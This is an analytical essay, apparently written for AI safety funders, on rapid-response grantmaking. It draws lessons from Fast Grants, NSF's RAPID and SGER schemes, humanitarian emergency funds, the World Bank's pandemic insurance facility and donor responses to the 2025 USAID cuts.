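InfluenceWatch, a partisan website about donors and nonprofits, summarises critics' two main complaints from press reports. It attributes to Vox the concern that fast review is less rigorous and favours prominent scientists over young ones. It also cites an October 2020 *Washington Post* report in which several researchers, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could lead to well-constructed studies.

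In response to concerns about rigour, the founders say they doubt more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions, though they do not claim that 48 hours is right for every fund. As far as their essay shows, this doubt rests on their own impression. They could have tested it cheaply by giving a second panel a full day on each of 50 applications and counting how often it disagreed with the first.

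The founders had expected scientists at the best universities to find money easily, and had hoped to help people elsewhere. Reviewers did not formally score an applicant's institution, but a large share of the grants still went to the top twenty universities. Many of those recipients had little or no other funding when they applied, so the grants may well have been needed, even if the distribution was unfair.

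But the founders did not publish how many applications came from those universities. If half the applicants worked at the top twenty, giving half the grants to people there would not be a sign of bias. The eligibility rule admitted only people who already ran their own research and had already turned it to Covid-19, which made reviewing faster but excluded most junior scientists. Mills, who admired the programme, attributed its success to funding people with a history of high productivity.

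*Not so fast with fast funding* (2022), published in the journal *Accountability in Research*, makes a more general objection. It accepts that Fast Grants succeeded as a response to the pandemic, but warns that making the approach standard across science would seriously harm transparency and equity. Some of the lack of transparency was unrelated to speed. Fast Grants' public list is incomplete because recipients could choose whether to be named. It could have required all recipients to be listed without delaying any grants.

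The list includes a grant to Hsu's own laboratory at Berkeley. This does not show that anyone acted improperly, and Hsu may have had no part in the decision. But the published rules, which cover eligibility, spending and reporting, include no procedure for applications from the programme's founders or reviewers. A fund can write a rule for such conflicts of interest before it opens and apply it in minutes, for example by sending these cases to an outsider.

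Fast Grants could also leave some questions about possible harm to other people to ethics boards, which had to approve trials on patients, and to university safety departments, which had to approve some laboratory work. The founders complained about the delays, but because of these boards, a hurried grant did not by itself allow anyone to give a patient a drug. An AI safety fund that pays an individual or a new nonprofit may be the only body that reviews the plan, so it cannot safely copy a review of a few minutes when a project might do serious damage.

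Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many efforts to improve science have had good intentions "but without good evidence" of whether they worked. His centre received a Fast Grant, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the programme. Fast Grants' founders had thousands of scored applications and a clear record of who was paid, and few funders have had better data for finding out whether their money was needed.

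### A written test of urgency

NSF makes fast grants through its Rapid Response Research (RAPID) scheme. Staff decide without outside referees, which Congress allows NSF to do for certain types of grant. *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, quotes the official test that RAPID is for "proposals having a severe urgency". NSF used the same phrase in an earlier scheme, SGER, where it referred to urgency "with regard to availability of data, equipment or facilities", including research on disasters.

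This test requires that something the research depends on is about to become unavailable. Neither the importance of the problem nor the applicant's need for money is enough. A team that wants to measure flood damage before the clean-up would pass easily, as would investigators with a few days' access to an AI company's records. A nonprofit that cannot meet its next payroll would probably fail, because it stands to lose staff rather than data.

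The wording requires applicants to show that waiting would destroy value, but it does not mention whether another funder would pay in time. Fast Grants did roughly the reverse, asking applicants to confirm that they needed more money and assuming that any useful Covid-19 project was urgent.

| Scheme | What applicants had to show | Who decided | Largest grant | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | Covid-19 work already under way, able to help within six months, and short of money | Founders' programme, advised by a panel of scientists | $500,000 | Decision in 48 hours (April 2020) or 14 days (July 2020) |
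| NSF's RAPID | "Severe urgency" | NSF staff | $300,000, for up to one year | Money usually in under a month |
| NSF's SGER, 1990–2006 | "Severe urgency", or one of four kinds of exploratory research | Usually one programme officer | $200,000, later $400,000 | Much faster than with outside referees |

NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the RAPID limit from $200,000 to its current level for awards made from 8 December 2025. The same notice set a minimum of two reviews for an ordinary full proposal and let NSF staff do at least one of them, which makes the ordinary procedure a little more like the fast one. The rules may soon change again. Cobb's *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (2026) reported in July that NSF had drafted a replacement for the whole policy guide.

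RAPID had its largest test in 2020. NSF had funded almost no pandemic research in the previous decade, but that year it made over 800 pandemic-related grants worth $140 million, an average of at most $175,000 each. Almost all came through RAPID and EAGER, a sister scheme for exploratory research that also doesn't use outside referees. NSF's pandemic grants peaked in May. The NIH spent about ten times as much over the year, but its grants peaked in September, close to its normal timetable.

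IFP attributes much of the difference to outside review, which Congress requires for most NIH grants. This is plausible, since an unpaid outside referee may take a week to answer a question that colleagues in one building could settle in an afternoon. But the NIH's fastest programme, RADx-Tech, suggests that outside reviewers need not be slow. It paid companies to expand production of Covid-19 tests and took an average of 35 days to fund a successful application. Its reviewers came largely from industry, and some worked 40 hours a week for little or no pay. Fast Grants also relied on outside scientists and was even faster.

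So a fund may be able to use outside experts if they have agreed in advance to drop other work when a request arrives. That may be harder to arrange for a small fund that receives two urgent requests a month than in a national emergency, when people volunteer.

IFP also argues that quality did not obviously suffer, citing RAPID successes such as the Johns Hopkins dashboard of Covid-19 cases and work on the first Covid-19 test to get US approval. As IFP admits, these examples cannot show whether quality suffered, because nobody compared a typical RAPID grant with a typical refereed one. IFP's stronger point is that in a crisis a few big successes matter more than the average project, so a funder should tolerate more failures. That holds as long as little beyond the grant money is lost when a project fails.

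### What NSF staff did when they could approve grants alone

NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) programme provides a longer record of staff making decisions without referees. It ran from 1990 to 2006 and made 4,972 awards worth $284 million in total, most of them far below the size limit. A programme officer, who manages grants in a particular field, could approve a proposal of a few pages on their own judgement, as a delegated approver does in a rapid-response fund.

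Wagner and Alexander (2013) evaluated the scheme for NSF in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*. Their team interviewed 20 programme managers, surveyed more than 4,000 grantees, of whom 80% replied, and examined how often other scientists had cited the work. They linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results, meaning results that changed a field or opened a new one. For comparison, they cite advice from the US National Academies that about 3% of high-risk projects might be expected to produce such results.

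In one case from the early 1990s, a researcher wanted to use a tiny hole in a membrane to detect genetic material, though nobody had yet suggested in a refereed journal that such holes could help to read DNA. The programme officer saw that success could make sequencing far cheaper and backed the work, which became a foundation for a new method of rapid sequencing. Another officer backed a study of genes and behaviour in honeybees, which few geneticists then considered suitable for such research. The study helped to start the field of sociogenomics.

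These cases are good evidence that one informed person can spot a promising small project without referees, but they don't show that officers chose better than referees would have. Wagner and Alexander had no comparison group, and they picked their cases from projects that grantees or officers had already described as important. They also left out urgent awards, which they thought needed a different kind of evaluation, so the study provides almost no evidence about judging whether a deadline is real.

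In 2005 the officers approved 76% of SGER proposals, more than three times the rate for refereed ones. The rate was high because most applicants had talked to an officer before writing anything, and those with unsuitable ideas could drop out at that point, which saved the officers time. Fast Grants instead used an open form, and about 4% of applications succeeded. A conversation wastes less of the applicant's time and lets the officer ask about other funders. But it leaves no record of refusals, and people who don't know an officer may never call.

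Officers could spend up to 5% of NSF's operating budget on SGER grants, but an internal review in 2001 found that they had spent only about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander report that urgent work made up less than 5% of SGER grants in any one year. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own count of titles, which includes 220 grants that mention Hurricane Katrina, which struck in 2005. The scheme made only about 300 awards in an average year. Urgent grants were probably rare in most years and much more common after a disaster.

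Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward staff for taking risks. They read the high success rate as a further sign of caution, since officers who took more risks would have had more failures. This inference is reasonable but unproven, because the 5% was a ceiling, not a target, and officers may have seen few proposals that suited the scheme.

In their essay, the founders of Fast Grants conclude from the pandemic that funding is slow partly because too few capable administrators have flexible budgets and the trust to use them. But NSF had given its officers such budgets, and the authority to skip referees, decades before Covid-19, and by 2001 they were using about an eighth of the money available. The difference in 2020 was that NSF publicly asked for pandemic proposals, and staff then approved hundreds of them within months. A fund that appoints a delegated approver should therefore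 also tell that person, and likely applicants, which situations it expects them to act on.

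## Disaster funds: criteria and triggers agreed before the emergency

Disaster relief agencies write down in advance which situations qualify for rapid funding and who may request it. When an earthquake strikes, they can check whether it fits the rules instead of arguing about eligibility. Some agencies also agree in advance on a trigger, such as a wind speed, that releases money without a new decision.

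### Who may ask, and what they must show

The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is the UN's largest emergency fund. Only UN agencies can receive its grants, and the senior UN official in the affected country normally makes the request. The Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads the UN's humanitarian office, makes the final decision and can approve money before receiving a request.

The CERF handbook (2025) lists three situations that qualify for a rapid grant: a sudden emergency, a sharp worsening of an existing crisis, and a need that aid workers can meet only during a short period. The country team must identify the recent event that caused the need and estimate how many people it affects and how severely. For a drought, the team must show that conditions are significantly worse than usual by comparing rainfall, harvests or malnutrition with a five-year trend.

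The team does not need to complete a full assessment first. In a paper on its decision-making, CERF (2025) says it uses whatever information is available in the first hours, such as the damage estimates that the US Geological Survey publishes within minutes of an earthquake. Staff then compare the request with past grants, using statistical models based on data since 2014. If the scale of the disaster is still unclear, they can pay the amount typically needed for that kind of disaster and add more later.

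CERF also keeps a written list of "life-saving criteria" describing the activities it normally pays for (CERF 2020). Only the Coordinator may make exceptions, and each applies to a single allocation. The handbook excludes root causes, routine programmes and funding gaps in existing work, though a new emergency and an old gap can be hard to separate. In October 2025 CERF gave $20 million for Sudan as fighting intensified. It later reported that the grant had helped prevent breaks in the supply of aid (*Update on the use of the Fund*, 2025), which is close to filling a funding gap in existing work.

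The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) runs the Disaster Response Emergency Fund (DREF). Only the movement's national societies can apply. In 2025 DREF allocated 77.4 million Swiss francs to 83 of them (IFRC, 2026). Under rules introduced that June, staff approve a request within 24 hours if it is eligible and compliant, and they immediately release 25% of the money (IFRC, *DREF 2025 Mid-year Report*, 2025).

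The Start Fund belongs to a network of more than 130 charities. Any member can raise an alert by sending the others a short note. The note must describe the crisis and people's needs and explain why the fund is suited to respond. Members decide whether to release money and how much. A committee of peers, local where possible, then chooses among the proposed projects (Start Network, *Crisis Anticipation Window Report 2019*, 2019). Each project can receive up to £300,000, according to the Scottish Government's *Humanitarian funding review*.

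Start Network's *Start Fund Impact Report 2024* (2024) counts 804 alerts since 2014, of which 582 led to funding. More than a quarter did not, although members may have withdrawn some of those.

| Fund | Who may ask | What they must show | Who decides | Published speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERF | Senior UN official in the country | A recent event, a rough estimate of need, and activities that fit the criteria | Emergency Relief Coordinator | In sudden crises, work starts within 48 hours of a request on average |
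| DREF | National Red Cross and Red Crescent societies | Eligibility and compliance with the rules | IFRC | Approval within 24 hours, with 25% released at once |
| Start Fund | Member charities | A short alert note | Members, then a committee of peers | About 72 hours from the alert |

These speeds are measured differently. CERF's 48-hour period ends when work starts, which can be before any money arrives. UN agencies may backdate a project by up to six weeks, though not to before the emergency began, and spend their own reserves until the money comes. The share of rapid-response projects that did so rose from 31% in 2019 to 50% in 2023. CERF also uses different starting points. *Facts and Figures* (2025) counts from the "funding request", but in notes for its advisory group CERF (2025) counts from the "funding application". A full application can come a week after the Coordinator has agreed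 to fund the response.

Sources also differ on what happens within the Start Fund's 72 hours. Charities receive the money in that time, according to the UK government's *Start Fund to support anticipatory flood response in Guatemala* (2025). But Start Network's *Start Fund* (2018) says only that the fund "initiates disbursement" by then, and its *Annual Report 2023* counts 72 hours from the alert to the selection of projects. A charity with savings could start work once its project is selected, but one without savings has to wait for the transfer.

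DevelopmentAid's *IFRC-DREF allocates 77.4 million Swiss francs globally in 2025* reports that the time from disaster to DREF approval in Africa fell from 12.4 days in 2024 to 3.2 days in 2025. Because this measure starts at the disaster, it includes the time a society takes to apply. An AI safety fund could publish the same measure for projects with a clear starting event, such as the opening of a consultation.

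### Delays before and after the decision

UN agencies often pay charities to do the work. CERF (2014) found that in 2012 they took an average of 43.3 working days, almost nine weeks, to pass on rapid-response money, down from 49.6 days in 2009. The figures are old, but a UK government assessment also found that such delays sometimes undermined CERF's speed. AI safety researchers who receive grants through a university or host charity face the same risk, so a fund should measure payment time up to the day they can spend the money.

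Other delays occur before anyone applies. An independent review of CERF's response to the 2015–2016 El Niño, which caused droughts and floods in many countries, found that CERF was often the first to provide money, but that in most cases country teams had applied only once people were already suffering. A quick procedure did not by itself make these teams act early, just as it did not lead NSF officers to spend most of their fast money.

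Independent consultants also review CERF's work every year, but the fund's secretariat commissions them (CERF, 2025), so the fund has some influence over which questions they study.

The Start Fund aims to help in crises that other donors overlook. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Start Fund involvement in 'under the radar' crises*, an outside analysis, recommends that the fund use one definition of such crises for both decisions and reporting. Otherwise a fund could approve grants under one definition and report results under another, without learning whether it reached the people it meant to help.

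CERF assesses the two parts of necessity largely through separate funding windows. In the rapid-response window, which provides about two-thirds of its grants, the main test is whether waiting would lead to deaths. The rest of the grants go to underfunded emergencies, which staff identify by using a public database of humanitarian funding to find countries whose appeals have raised less than average, then comparing how severe the needs are.

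CERF staff consider other donors when they make rapid grants, but displacing another donor's money matters less when nearly every appeal is underfunded. By November 2025, donors had provided only $11.3 billion of the $45.4 billion that humanitarian agencies needed for the year. If another donor pays for one clinic, a second clinic probably has no funding. AI safety has no comparable database of needs and funding, so a fund there has to check each case itself.

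CERF can also lend money to an agency whose funding is late. It keeps $30 million for this purpose and normally asks for copies of donors' pledge letters. The United Nations report *Central Emergency Response Fund* (2023) describes four loans made in 2022, worth $57 million in total. The borrowers had repaid all of them by the end of March 2023.

A fund that misjudges whether another donor would support the applicant loses less if it has made a loan instead of a grant, because it gets its money back if the other donor pays. A loan also tests the applicant's confidence, since a team that expects a grant next month has little reason to refuse one. But a small nonprofit may be unable to repay if the grant never arrives, so the fund should agree beforehand whether it would forgive the debt.

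### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

Even with written criteria, someone must request the money and someone else must approve it. The World Bank tried to make approval automatic with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), which insured the world's poorest countries against outbreaks of certain diseases. Investors provided $425 million of cover, according to Artemis' *World Bank's PEF to pay another $20m for Congo Ebola response*. If an outbreak met fixed conditions, the investors would lose some of their money and the affected countries would receive it. A separate "cash window" allowed a steering body to approve payments at its discretion.

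For Ebola, the insurance was to pay $45 million after 250 deaths and more after 750, but Strohecker reported that it also required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country. The outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, nearly all of them in Congo, so the insurance paid nothing. The steering body approved $20 million from the cash window in February 2019, and the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility Pays Out Additional US$30 Million* (2019) records a second payment that August.

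Michael Bennett, who ran the World Bank's structured finance team, defended the bonds by telling Strohecker that they were meant to cover events that crossed borders. By that standard the trigger worked as designed, but Congo's hospitals needed money whether or not the virus reached another country. Insurers use "basis risk" to mean the chance that a trigger's measurement won't match the real loss. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) argue that good forecasting is needed to manage this risk, but that public trust in a trigger also requires openness, local input and accountable decisions.

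COVID-19 met the definition only after it had spread widely. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* records that an outside agent found on 16 April 2020 that the conditions for a payout had been met. That was five weeks after the World Health Organization had called the outbreak a pandemic. CERF, relying on judgement, had released its first $15 million before that declaration.

Even then, the trigger determined only whether the insurance would pay. The steering body still had to divide $195.84 million among 64 countries, which it did on 27 April. All the money had reached them by 30 September, according to the World Bank (2020), so some countries may have waited five months after the allocation.

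The facility had some success. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, points out that it paid out more than all the public money invested in it. When the trigger was met, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total. Limited testing may partly explain the low figure, but the figure still suggests that many of these countries had time to prepare. The World Bank closed the facility in April 2021.

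A trigger prevents arguments during a crisis because everyone has accepted the definition before knowing who will benefit. But its designers must guess what the next emergency will look like, and a wrong guess is hard to correct once the emergency has begun. The PEF's cash window partly made up for this weakness in Congo. A fund that relies on triggers should also keep some money that a delegated approver can spend on events its triggers don't cover.

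The Red Cross fund reduced the problem by choosing a broader measure. Its insurance pays when the cost of responding to disasters passes a threshold, which first happened in 2024 (IFRC, 2025). The payout was 14.4 million Swiss francs, according to Climate Centre's *IFRC emergency fund's 'pivotal year' driven by intensifying climate and complex emergencies* (2025). A threshold based on costs can cover a year of many moderate disasters as well as a single huge one. But the fund's own decisions affect those costs, so an insurer has to trust how the fund approves grants.

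### Releasing money on a forecast

Other schemes release money before the disaster. CERF had already agreed on triggers and plans for hurricanes in Haiti and Cuba, so when Hurricane Melissa approached in October 2025, it released $4 million for Haiti on 21 October and $4 million for Cuba on 24 October, days before the worst of the storm. It had no such plan for Jamaica, where the Coordinator fast-tracked another $4 million when the hurricane made landfall on 28 October. That decision was based on judgement, but the storm-tracking tools developed for Haiti and Cuba helped to speed it up.

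Each plan combines a forecast threshold, a set of projects and money reserved to pay for them. Agreeing on a plan can take several months, but payment can then be quick. In Bangladesh in July 2024, CERF released money 16 minutes after flood warnings, and its partners reached people five days before the flood peaked, while the roads were still open. Charities have a similar scheme called Start Ready, which has paid out more than $28 million since 2022, according to the Anticipation Hub, a network for this kind of work.

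CERF has also set a condition for a single storm. Two days before Cyclone Chido reached Mozambique in December 2024, the Coordinator approved $4 million on condition that sustained winds at landfall reached at least 118 km/h. The winds reached that speed, and CERF made the allocation within hours. Setting this condition took far less preparation than a full plan, though CERF benefited from work already under way on a storm trigger.

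A forecast trigger can release money for a disaster that never comes or fail to release it before a real one. Relief workers call the first mistake "acting in vain", and forecasters call it a false alarm. In a fundraising false alarm, however, the need may be real, as it was for the malaria campaigns of 2025.

To estimate how often each mistake will occur, designers apply the trigger to old forecasts and compare the results with what happened. Suppose a river had six severe floods in 30 years, and the fund is choosing between two thresholds:

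| Release money when the forecast chance of a flood is at least | Times money is released | Floods caught | Times in vain | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If each release costs $4 million, the lower threshold costs $20 million more over the 30 years and catches two more floods. If early action prevents more than $10 million of losses per flood, the fund should choose the lower threshold and accept that four of its nine releases will be in vain. The money from those four may not be entirely wasted, because cash helps a poor family even if the river doesn't flood.

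But six floods are a small sample, and climate change makes old records a weaker guide. The Climate Centre's *Future fit anticipatory action* recommends considering emerging risks as well as historical data, and running regular simulations to test the plans.

CERF generally supports triggers for severe events expected once every three to five years, and it usually reserves the money for two years. If the events are independent from year to year, a one-in-five-year trigger has a 36% chance of releasing money at least once in those two years, and a one-in-three-year trigger has a 56% chance. Much of the money will therefore go unused in any given country, which CERF accepts in order to have it ready.

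Evaluations suggest that the approach helps. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, reviewed German funding for early action and found clear evidence that it reduced losses and helped prevent irreversible harm. It also found weak links between the money for designing plans and the money for carrying them out. Anticipation Hub's research summary *Beyond 'Does it work?'* concludes that results vary with the severity of the disaster and the size of cash payments, but that few studies were designed to find out why.

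### What an AI safety fund could copy

An AI safety fund could most easily copy the practice of keeping a list of approved applicants. All three disaster funds deal with organisations they already know, so they can do much of their due diligence before an emergency. Checking applicants in advance could spare an AI safety fund the long wait for legal checks on a foreign nonprofit.

Such a list excludes newcomers, including researchers who have just left an AI company and have no organisation yet. An approved charity could receive grants on their behalf. To avoid the delays that CERF's partners experienced, the fund should require the charity to agree in advance to pass the money on within a few days.

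The fund could also require applicants to name a recent event, give its date, and explain why the situation is unusual. A newly published draft regulation would meet this test. A group that runs short of money every spring would fail it but might still deserve an ordinary grant.

Country teams and CERF sometimes prepare applications before a storm season and keep them on file, which can bring payment forward by weeks. A policy group could do the same with an AI safety fund for a bill it expects in the spring. The fund would review the budget and possible harms in January, and pay only if a legislative committee schedules the bill. By then, it would mainly need to check whether another donor had already funded the work.

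Forecast triggers are harder to copy because they depend on long records of similar events. AI safety has had few comparable emergencies, so a fund cannot calculate how often a trigger would have released money for emergencies that never came. It can only test the trigger on hypothetical cases and the few real ones.

An AI safety fund could also easily repeat the World Bank's mistake. If a fund had decided in 2025 to pay for investigations only after an AI cyberattack caused $100 million of damage, the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, even though the investigation was urgent.

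Applicants could also manipulate triggers that, unlike hurricanes, depend on their own actions. If a fund promised to pay whenever a team had less than two months' payroll left, it would reward teams for running down their savings. It is safer to use events that somebody else controls and documents, such as a regulator's notice or another funder's written refusal.

Disaster funds can spread their risk because a drought in one country usually has little to do with a cyclone in another. AI safety emergencies are more likely to coincide, since a single bill or the loss of one major donor could affect many groups. Suppose a fund makes ten promises of $100,000, each with a one-in-four chance of being called on in a given year. It would pay $250,000 a year on average. But if one event could trigger all ten promises, the fund needs the full $1 million available.

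## The 2025 aid cuts: judging need when the gap may close by itself

On 20 January 2025 a US executive order paused foreign aid for a 90-day review. The US government supplied about a fifth of the world's health aid, much of it through the US Agency for International Development (USAID). It now ordered the charities running its programmes to stop work. Their funding had stopped, but it might restart any day.

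Over the following months, officials ended some programmes, exempted others as life-saving, and reversed some of these decisions. GiveWell (2025) describes charities that were told their funding had been restored and learned two days later that the notice was a mistake. Private donors had far too little money to replace USAID, so they needed to identify the programmes that would stay unfunded, and to do so before the staff left.

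Even estimates of the size of the cuts depended on how people counted. Founders Pledge's *How We’re Amplifying Donor Impact in a Post-USAID Landscape* cites leaked spreadsheets showing that the government had terminated over 86% of its aid programmes. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington, put the cuts at about 34% by value, with lighter cuts in humanitarian relief and HIV. A donor who relied on the first figure would expect almost every gap to last, even though most of the money survived by CGD's estimate.

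### How six people sorted 22,700 entries

Project Resource Optimization (PRO) began in February 2025, when a few foundations asked former USAID staff which programmes to save first. In *Racing to Preserve Life-saving USAID Programs with the Project Resource Optimization Team*, Collinson interviews two of its founders, Caitlin Tulloch and Robert Rosenbaum. Their team of six started from a public database of US foreign aid and narrowed it in stages.

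| What PRO did | What remained |
|---|---|
| Downloaded all commitments for the 2024 financial year | About 22,700 entries worth $35.5 billion |
| Kept about 20 of 90 purposes, in countries with incomes below about $8,000 a head | About 2,000 entries worth $9 billion |
| Grouped entries into projects and dropped unsuitable types, such as administrative support | About 600 projects |
| Questioned the charities and estimated cost-effectiveness | About 80 projects, all funded by September 2025 |

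The entries contained too little detail to judge a project, so the team also interviewed experts and read about 200 press articles on cancelled programmes. This turned up some projects the filters had missed.

PRO then sent the charities a form asking which services they provided, how many people they would reach, where, and at what cost. In Rosenbaum's *How to Triage Billions in Aid Cuts*, the founder recalls worrying about how much to ask of charities that were already short of staff. The team asked only for enough information to roughly estimate cost-effectiveness, using published evidence on services such as vaccination. It checked whether each project met a minimum standard and did not rank those that did. Donors could then choose among them based on their own priorities, such as child health in Africa.

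PRO approached each charity about all its projects together, which gave the charity a reason to be candid. Some told PRO that one project's US money was coming back and that it should help another instead. A charity with only one project would lose money by saying that its funding was coming back. An AI safety fund could ask an applicant with several projects which one is least likely to find other support.

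The team also asked charities to shrink their requests, because it doubted that any private donor would pay $10 million for one project. In Mozambique, the health organisation JSI cut a broad programme down to childhood vaccination, and four groups of donors paid for it.

The list included a few unfinished research projects. Rosenbaum cites a $1.5 million study that needs another $200,000, and describes the payment as unlocking $1.5 million of evidence. But the $1.3 million already spent can't be recovered, so a donor should ask only whether the finished results are worth $200,000. They may well be, since repeating the study would cost far more.

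By 24 September donors had given more than $110 million to about 80 projects, an average of roughly $1.4 million each. According to the Center for Global Development's *PRO Initiative Reaches Funding Milestone for about 80 Projects* (2025), every project in the first wave had money for another 12 months. DIV Fund's *Project Resource Optimization* shows that PRO still recommends newly vetted projects, although in May Tulloch had not expected it to become a permanent clearing house for new ones.

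### Some charities had more time than PRO thought

PRO first assumed, from what it was hearing, that charities could last only weeks or months. This was true for some, because USAID's strict accounting rules left them little spare money, and many spent first and claimed it back later, so they were already owed money when the payments stopped. But Rosenbaum says other organisations survived longer than the team expected. Those with other income could cover the gap for a time, and many eventually received what the government owed them for past work.

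A fund can estimate how long a charity can last from three figures: the share of its income that has stopped, the savings it is free to spend, and the money it is still owed. Suppose two charities each spend $200,000 a month, and both truthfully report that they have lost their US funding. The first got all its income from USAID and has $100,000 in free savings, so it can last two weeks. The second got 30% of its income from USAID and has $360,000 in free savings, so it is short $60,000 a month and can last six months.

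Other projects closed while PRO was still looking for donors. By mid-2025 it had found nearly $46 million for over 30 programmes, and nearly 50 more were waiting. Center for Global Development's *The High Cost of Pausing Life-Saving Aid* (2025) reports that at least as many projects left the list because they were no longer viable as because they were funded. Taken literally, that means at least 30 closures. The September claim that every first-wave project had received money therefore probably leaves out projects that closed before they received any.

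In May Tulloch predicted that most of the listed projects would have to shut by the end of the summer if nobody paid. Donors did pay, so nobody can check the prediction on the projects they funded. PRO could roughly estimate how often such gaps close without its help by looking at the 500 or so projects that it considered but never recommended. It could ask how many were still running a year later and who had paid. Some of these projects were presumably weaker, and others had already got their US money back, so PRO would need to count those groups separately.

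### GiveWell's six weeks on one grant

Unlike PRO, which advised other people on what to fund, GiveWell had its own money to commit. In its 2025 grantmaking year, GiveWell approved 131 grants worth $418 million. Of these, 25 grants worth about $53 million were direct responses to the aid cuts. Early in the year, its research director formed a rapid-response team that could make grants with somewhat less due diligence than usual. GiveWell (2025) reports that the team made $5–10 million in grants before its work moved to the specialist teams.

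GiveWell could act fastest on malaria, where its staff already knew the charities and had studied the programmes. It knew few people in HIV, because the US had funded that field so heavily that GiveWell had seldom needed contacts there. By December it had made no new HIV grants in response to the cuts. Dilhan Perera, who worked on HIV at GiveWell, said in its *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025) that it might have been faster to first find out where the gaps were and refine the cost-effectiveness estimates later.

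The rapid-response team's best-documented case is a $1.9 million grant to ALIMA, a medical charity that had lost its US funding. ALIMA paid about two-thirds of the health workers at some 16 clinics and hospitals in northern Cameroon, in an area with armed conflict and a camp of 80,000 displaced people.

GiveWell's *ALIMA — Primary Healthcare and Malnutrition Treatment in Far North Cameroon* (2026) reports that the investigation took four to six weeks, compared with the usual two to three months. In an interview, the researchers also recalled about six weeks between their first calls with ALIMA and the decision. But according to the summary of that interview in GiveWell (2025), the investigation began in March. GiveWell approved the grant on 3 June, at least nine weeks later, so the shorter figure probably leaves out some early work.

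Whichever date is right, the team skipped much of GiveWell's usual preparation. GiveWell normally spends months, and sometimes years, learning about a programme before formally investigating it. It had funded ALIMA's work on malnutrition before, but had little experience of judging a general health service. The team therefore built three rough models instead of a single detailed one. Its best estimates were that the grant would do 7 to 9 times as much good as giving people the same money in cash. GiveWell's standard is 10 times, and the grant passed only because the team believed the models left out some benefits, such as help with vaccine supplies.

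The team could not visit the clinics and relied heavily on ALIMA's own data. Its main outside check was a conversation on 30 May with the director of a hospital where ALIMA worked. Childs (2026) reports in *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap* that the director predicted a catastrophe if ALIMA left and saw no real alternative. The director did not work for ALIMA, but the hospital depended on ALIMA's staff and stood to benefit from the grant.

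GiveWell guessed that 30% of patients would find treatment elsewhere if ALIMA left, and this was one of its most important guesses. It thought that 50% would make the grant too weak. In the main model, that change alone would lower the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness from 8 times that of cash transfers to less than 6 times. GiveWell investigated the need for health care much more thoroughly than the need for its own money, and acknowledged that it had not looked deeply into whether another donor, the government or another charity might step in.

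The research director later said that the team had spent too long trying to determine the local death rate. Alice Redfern, who worked on the grant, explained that the results were so close to GiveWell's standard that such details mattered. Both points are reasonable, because under the value-of-information formula a fact is most useful when the decision is close, but only if it can be found. Reliable death rates barely existed for this population, and people moved so often that even a good figure would soon have been out of date. GiveWell would probably have learned more from a few calls to other donors.

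Services shrank while GiveWell investigated. In April ALIMA said it was supporting four health centres in one area, down from 14. It had kept its contracts with the withdrawn staff so that they could return quickly. GiveWell reports that ALIMA still needed a month or two after the grant to renegotiate with the health ministry and return to its former scale. Patients had to wait through this restart as well as the investigation, so a fund should ask how long a paused project would take to restart.

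GiveWell also wrote down predictions it could check later, such as a 50% chance that ALIMA would treat more than 12,000 young children for malnutrition or malaria by June 2026. Any fund can do this in a few minutes, even when rushed.

### A false alarm delayed the bed nets

When the cuts began, GiveWell's malaria-prevention team was investigating bed-net campaigns that would have reached perhaps 2 million young children and had a very good chance of meeting GiveWell's standard. The team paused this work to prepare for larger gaps that the US might leave, but many of those gaps never appeared because the money came back. According to GiveWell, the pause delayed both the decision on the original campaigns and the campaigns themselves.

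The false alarm took up GiveWell researchers' time, and children who might have had nets sooner had to wait, but GiveWell did not waste a grant. Alex Bowles, who leads the team, still thinks the decision was right, because the larger gaps could have been even more valuable to fill.

Bowles may be right even though the alarm was false. Suppose the campaigns are worth $10 million and the pause loses a fifth of that, or $2 million. If there is a 25% chance that large gaps will appear, and being ready for them is worth $12 million, preparing gains $3 million on average. That exceeds the $2 million loss, so the team should prepare, even though there is a 75% chance that it will delay the nets for nothing. If the chance of large gaps is below one in six, it should carry on with the nets. A team that pauses its work should also set a date for reviewing the decision, because a false alarm does more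 harm the longer the pause lasts.

There was also some reason to expect the best programmes to recover their funding first. GiveWell's research director thought only 5–10% of USAID's budget would have met GiveWell's standard even if the agency had spent it perfectly. Governments then tended to protect the same programmes, such as the supply of malaria drugs to clinics. The Center for Global Development's *These USAID Awards Were Saving Lives. Reverse the Cuts or Reissue Them* finds that life-saving programmes had considerably smaller cuts than the rest of USAID's work.

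GiveWell saved its researchers' time by letting a charity it knew well decide which small gaps to fill. In February 2025 it gave the Clinton Health Access Initiative $250,000 to spend at the charity's discretion on things such as port fees, fuel and emergency drugs. GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) — Malaria Funding Gaps* (2025) explains that investigating each gap separately would have caused delays and made the money much less useful. This approach works if the fund trusts the other organisation's judgement and that organisation hears about gaps before the fund does. An AI safety fund could make a similar grant to a research centre that often hosts visiting researchers, for example to cover short gaps in their pay.

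### Guarantees that pay only while the gap lasts

GiveWell's part payments for the 2025 malaria campaigns also served as a funding guarantee, so it had less need to guess whether US money would arrive. In these campaigns, health workers give young children preventive drugs each month during the rainy season. The charities had to prepare in April and May, before they knew whether the US would fund campaigns starting in June or July.

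Before each monthly payment, GiveWell asked the charity whether its US funding had resumed. If it had, GiveWell could stop paying, and the charity would return any unspent money. GiveWell says it committed about $8 million in total and spent about $4 million.

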